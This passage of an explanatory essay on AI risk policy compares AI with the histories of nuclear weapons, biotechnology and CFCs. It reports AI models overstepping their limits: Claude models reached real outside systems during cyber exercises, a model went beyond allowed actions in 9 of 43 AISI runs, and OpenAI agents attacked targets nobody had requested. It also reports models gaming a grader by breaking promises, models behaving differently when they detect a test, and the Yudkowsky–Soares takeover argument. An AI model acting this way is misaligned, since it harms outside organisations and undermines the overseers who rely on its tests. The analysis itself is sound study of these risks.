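Amodei's essay proposes stricter American rules. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) and submit it to outside testing. They would also have to admit evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei elsewhere compares these evaluators to the supervisors that governments sometimes place inside banks. They would see more than nuclear inspectors who check only declared material, a limit that let Iraq hide a weapons programme. The other two proposals would slow AI development itself. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help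 build later ones. The other would let the government block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

### Six weeks of delay

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these proposals on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast quantity of text and other data.) Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match what people intend) and to protect the finished model from theft. No incident prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

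The table shows forecasters' estimates of how much time such measures gain. Lifland made the estimates for the automation of research and office work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives those for superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | Delay until AI automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
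|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland's only estimate for the six-week training delay is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers kept working, and the training run that starts in January can use what they learned in the meantime. A waiting period has a larger effect because it keeps researchers from using the best model, but they can still use the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

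The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other. If AI contributes less to research than the model assumes, keeping the newest system out of the laboratory would also gain less time.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company could give up that much of its lead and still postpone the danger by only two or three days, which is a good reason to want a law that slows everyone down. Amodei argued in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide between a sixth and a third of that extra time.

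Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China allows, so the two governments would have to slow down together. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits. Both sides worry about China, but the AI Futures Project thinks an American pause could start negotiations, while Amodei thinks it would risk losing the race.

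### Imitations of Asilomar

AI researchers have tried to copy the biologists who controlled their own research in the 1970s. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to the conference centre at Asilomar where the biologists had met. They produced 23 voluntary principles, which thousands of people have since signed. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

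Blue and Hogan point out that the AI researchers reversed the biologists' order. The biologists stopped first and then met to decide on rules, whereas the AI researchers agreed on principles and called for a pause more than five years later. The AI principles were also vague. The biologists' rules specified which cabinet to use for which DNA, but the principle that AI should benefit everyone rules out hardly any experiments.

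The more important difference is that the biologists observed their moratorium, while no leading AI company paused in 2023. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded a new AI company that year. Amodei now argues that a pause then made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn about later dangers would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. His argument relies partly on hindsight, and companies could have used the time to improve security or prepare laws. But unlike the 2023 letter, the biologists' moratorium had a definite purpose, which was to hold one meeting about a short list of experiments.

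*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is closer to the biologists' letter, because the people who signed it do the work themselves. The signers, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warn that AI could soon improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They don't promise to stop, but they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI down. They explain that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone.

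Blue and Hogan describe a meeting in 2000 where participants, including many of the original organisers, concluded that the 1975 approach no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had made scientists less credible as judges of their own work. AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1975 had. In *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025), the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser compare AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology and forensic science, and conclude that AI needs continuing democratic oversight.

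Under self-regulation, Anthropic has still gone further than any law requires by admitting outside evaluators. But AI companies raise their own money, so no public body has the power over them that the National Institutes of Health had over biologists through research funding.

### Chips and fissile material

Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely by restricting plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalents for AI are advanced chips. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of them, and their supply chain is even narrower than the one for nuclear fuel. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. A large data centre is also hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a city. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the best chips to China,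 though it has changed the limits several times.

The comparison fails in one important way. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes, but the amount of computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as programmers find better methods. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Five years contain 7.5 such periods, so if the trend continued, the same result would take

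2⁷·⁵ ≈ 180

times less computing. An inspector who could safely ignore a small cluster of chips today would have to start looking for it a few years later. Chip controls could therefore delay a country that wanted to build the most capable system, but they would be a poor way to keep an existing ability from spreading for good.

Chips are also ordinary commercial goods. Hardly anyone has a reason to buy weapons-grade uranium, but hospitals, banks and film studios all buy computing, and customers abroad can rent it without importing any chips. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told a Senate hearing that computers containing Nvidia's chips were probably being smuggled, according to PBS News. Smuggled parts helped Pakistan too, but it still had to spend years enriching its own uranium, whereas smuggled chips are ready to use.

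A country can also benefit from other people's chips through *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters quoted one American official who thought distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stealing a model would be faster. A trained model is a file, and a thief would need far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. By contrast, the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible bomb design but would still have needed plutonium. Better protection against theft, one of the reasons for Anthropic's delay, may therefore matter as much as export controls.

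Export controls have probably helped keep American companies ahead, but Amodei estimates that their models lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months at most. Pakistan and North Korea took far longer to build a bomb, which gave other governments more time to find out and respond.

### Do AI systems pursue aims of their own?

The fear of losing control of AI depends on two beliefs. One is that training can give a system aims its developers did not intend. The other is that a capable system with such aims would try to take power from people or keep them from switching it off. If either belief is false, the fear of a deliberate takeover by AI rests on a faulty premise, like the fear that K-12 would cause an epidemic. Misuse would still be possible, because it requires only people with bad intentions.

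Accidents during tests support the first belief. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, in that they were ready to do harm to finish the task, and that their reasoning was biased, in that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise from the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model largely carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

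The British government's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it tested one of the same models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the testers had allowed in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

These incidents don't support the second belief. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) interprets them, and an incident at OpenAI, the same way. In one case a model stopped on its own after realising it had reached a system unrelated to the exercise, although Anthropic's reruns suggest this was partly luck.

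The distinction matters less if a system can do great harm while pursuing only the task it was given. Amodei makes this point about the OpenAI incident, in which many agents working together attacked targets that were unrelated to the task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a similar but more capable group could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. People could lose control of reckless systems even if those systems did not seek power.

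The fault may be fixable. In a simulated copy of the most serious incident, the model involved would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement but could not identify a single cause of the original behaviour. Its pre-release tests had also failed to reveal how serious the problem was.

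### Looking for AI's polyoma experiment

Rowe and Martin tested the main fear about recombinant DNA by recreating the imagined accident in mice. The closest equivalent in AI so far is an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which tested whether a model tries to do what people want or only what earns it a high score.

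In *reinforcement learning*, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, an honest model and one that only seeks reward behave identically. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

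They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Because the copies differed only in the documents they had read, each serves as a comparison group for the other. The late version's honesty depended mostly on the grader's apparent preferences, and that dependence had grown during training. The experimenters also tested their method on cases where they knew the answer, much as Rowe and Martin had done with free viral DNA. They trained three other models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly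 identified whom each model had been trained to please.

The result was the opposite of the reassuring one in mice. It supports the view that training can produce unintended aims, and it suggests that more training of this kind makes the problem worse. But o3 is several generations old, companies do give the models they release safety training, and most of the experiment involved programming. Højmark and colleagues also warn that models sometimes identify such a conflict between grader and users as a test and choose the answer they predict the evaluator wants.

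In a better experiment, outsiders would apply the same method to each new model before and after safety training. Researchers would say beforehand which results would count as reassuring, and plant an unwanted aim in some models to make sure the test could detect it. If the difference shrank towards zero as models became more capable, that would be good evidence that safety training works. If it kept growing, companies would have a specific reason to stop.

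Even that experiment would not show whether a system that could take power would do so. Researchers can stage an opportunity, but a capable model may notice that it isn't real. Anthropic's newer models acted harmfully in the simulated incident only after stating, correctly, that it was a simulation, so nobody knows what they would have done on the real internet. Rowe and Martin did not have this problem, because mice can't recognize a test and change their behavior. Giving a dangerous system a real opportunity to take power would risk it doing so, much as making a mirror bacterium would risk the harm that researchers fear from it.

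Misuse is easier to study. Researchers can give one group of beginners an AI system and another only ordinary internet access, then compare how well they do at harmless laboratory tasks. If the groups do equally well, AI is not yet adding much to the danger of misuse, and researchers can repeat the comparison with each new model.

### Normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world about as slowly as electricity did. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. The paper separates inventing better AI methods from the much slower work of turning them into products and persuading organisations to rely on them. For example, an AI system that passes a law exam still can't do most of a lawyer's job.

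Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes are most dangerous. Hospitals, for example, have been cautious about prediction software since a widely used tool missed many cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they argue that AI in such work already faces "extremely strong safety-related speed limits", often enforced by regulators.

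"AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes intelligence from power. A capable system can do only what its owners give it the means to do, and engineers can limit it in many ways, such as restricting its permissions, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. A system that disastrously misunderstood its instructions would fail at small tasks first, so nobody would trust it with large ones. To counter misuse, the paper favours strengthening the targets. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can catch the fraud when it arrives. The paper argues that restrictions on the technology would fail as knowledge spread, and would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to keep it.

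The incidents of 2026 partly support them. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet, an ordinary engineering precaution. But the incidents also show that companies don't always take precautions they know about. The AI Futures Project makes a similar reply about speed limits, pointing to an influential website that had just released an untested AI update.

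The argument about slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies. They can use their own tools without a regulator's approval, and they already use AI for most of their programming. If AI research speeds up there, slow adoption in hospitals won't matter much. The AI Futures Project calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, because it expects AI to enter a cycle of self-improvement that would make the limits they describe irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that faster research would still depend on the outside world, which would be slow to adopt its results. That is plausible for medicine but less so for cyberattacks.

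### One chance to get it right

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They begin with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it, and nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to say what the system is trying to do.

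Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, but it gave them a desire for sex and sweet food, not for descendants. Once people had the means, they invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, a system might have aims that produce good behaviour in training but very different behaviour once it has more options. Having more energy and materials, and not being switched off, would help it achieve almost any aim. A superintelligent system would therefore take resources that people need to live, even if it hated no one.

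Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect engineers to fix the problem in time, because engineers usually learn from failures, and nobody could correct a failure by a system able to overpower humanity. Every earlier test would involve a system too weak to overpower humanity, and its good behaviour might not carry over to a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban, enforced by monitoring advanced chips.

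The reward-seeking experiment fits the first part of this argument well. But AI developers, unlike evolution, can look for an unwanted aim, change the training and try again, as Anthropic seems to have done with recklessness. Amodei has also described the idea that an AI system would devote itself to a single narrow goal as a hidden assumption. A reader's reply in *On the Adolescence of Technology* objects that Yudkowsky argues for this idea rather than assuming it. That is fair, but observations of the systems people build are stronger evidence than an argument about how ideal agents would behave, and so far those systems have been reckless in their tasks rather than devoted to a secret plan.

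Much depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. If its abilities grow in small steps, each generation will probably cause accidents that people can survive and learn from, like those of 2026, and the evidence from one will mostly apply to the next. If AI automates its own development and improves enormously within months, people may learn little about the new systems from testing the old ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would then be right that people have only one chance, even if they are wrong to be so certain of the outcome.

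### What is new about AI

No earlier technology in this comparison sped up its own development as directly as AI could. Nuclear bombs and CFCs did not help researchers design their successors. Governments had 13 years between Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and they needed most of that time. If the forecasts for 2027 are even roughly right, lawmakers will have much less time, and technical difficulty may not delay AI long enough for regulation to catch up.

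The ability of AI systems to recognise tests is also new. Nitrogen nuclei fuse at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring them. Good test results are less reassuring for an AI system, because it may behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

Other features of advanced AI are less new than people often claim. Software can copy itself, but so can microbes, and the biologists of 1974 had to plan for that. Like AI, nuclear technology has both peaceful and dangerous uses, in power and in bombs. Using AI to guard against other AI resembles Drexler's shield of defensive nanomachines, and raises Joy's question of who would control the shield.

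Before AI, people also warned about technologies while building them, as Teller and Berg did, and companies asked for rules on their own products. DuPont endorsed limits on CFCs in 1986, when it expected to have substitutes to sell. AI companies have no such substitute ready. They could sell weaker or more specialised systems, but customers would have little reason to buy these if they could get the most capable ones from a competitor.
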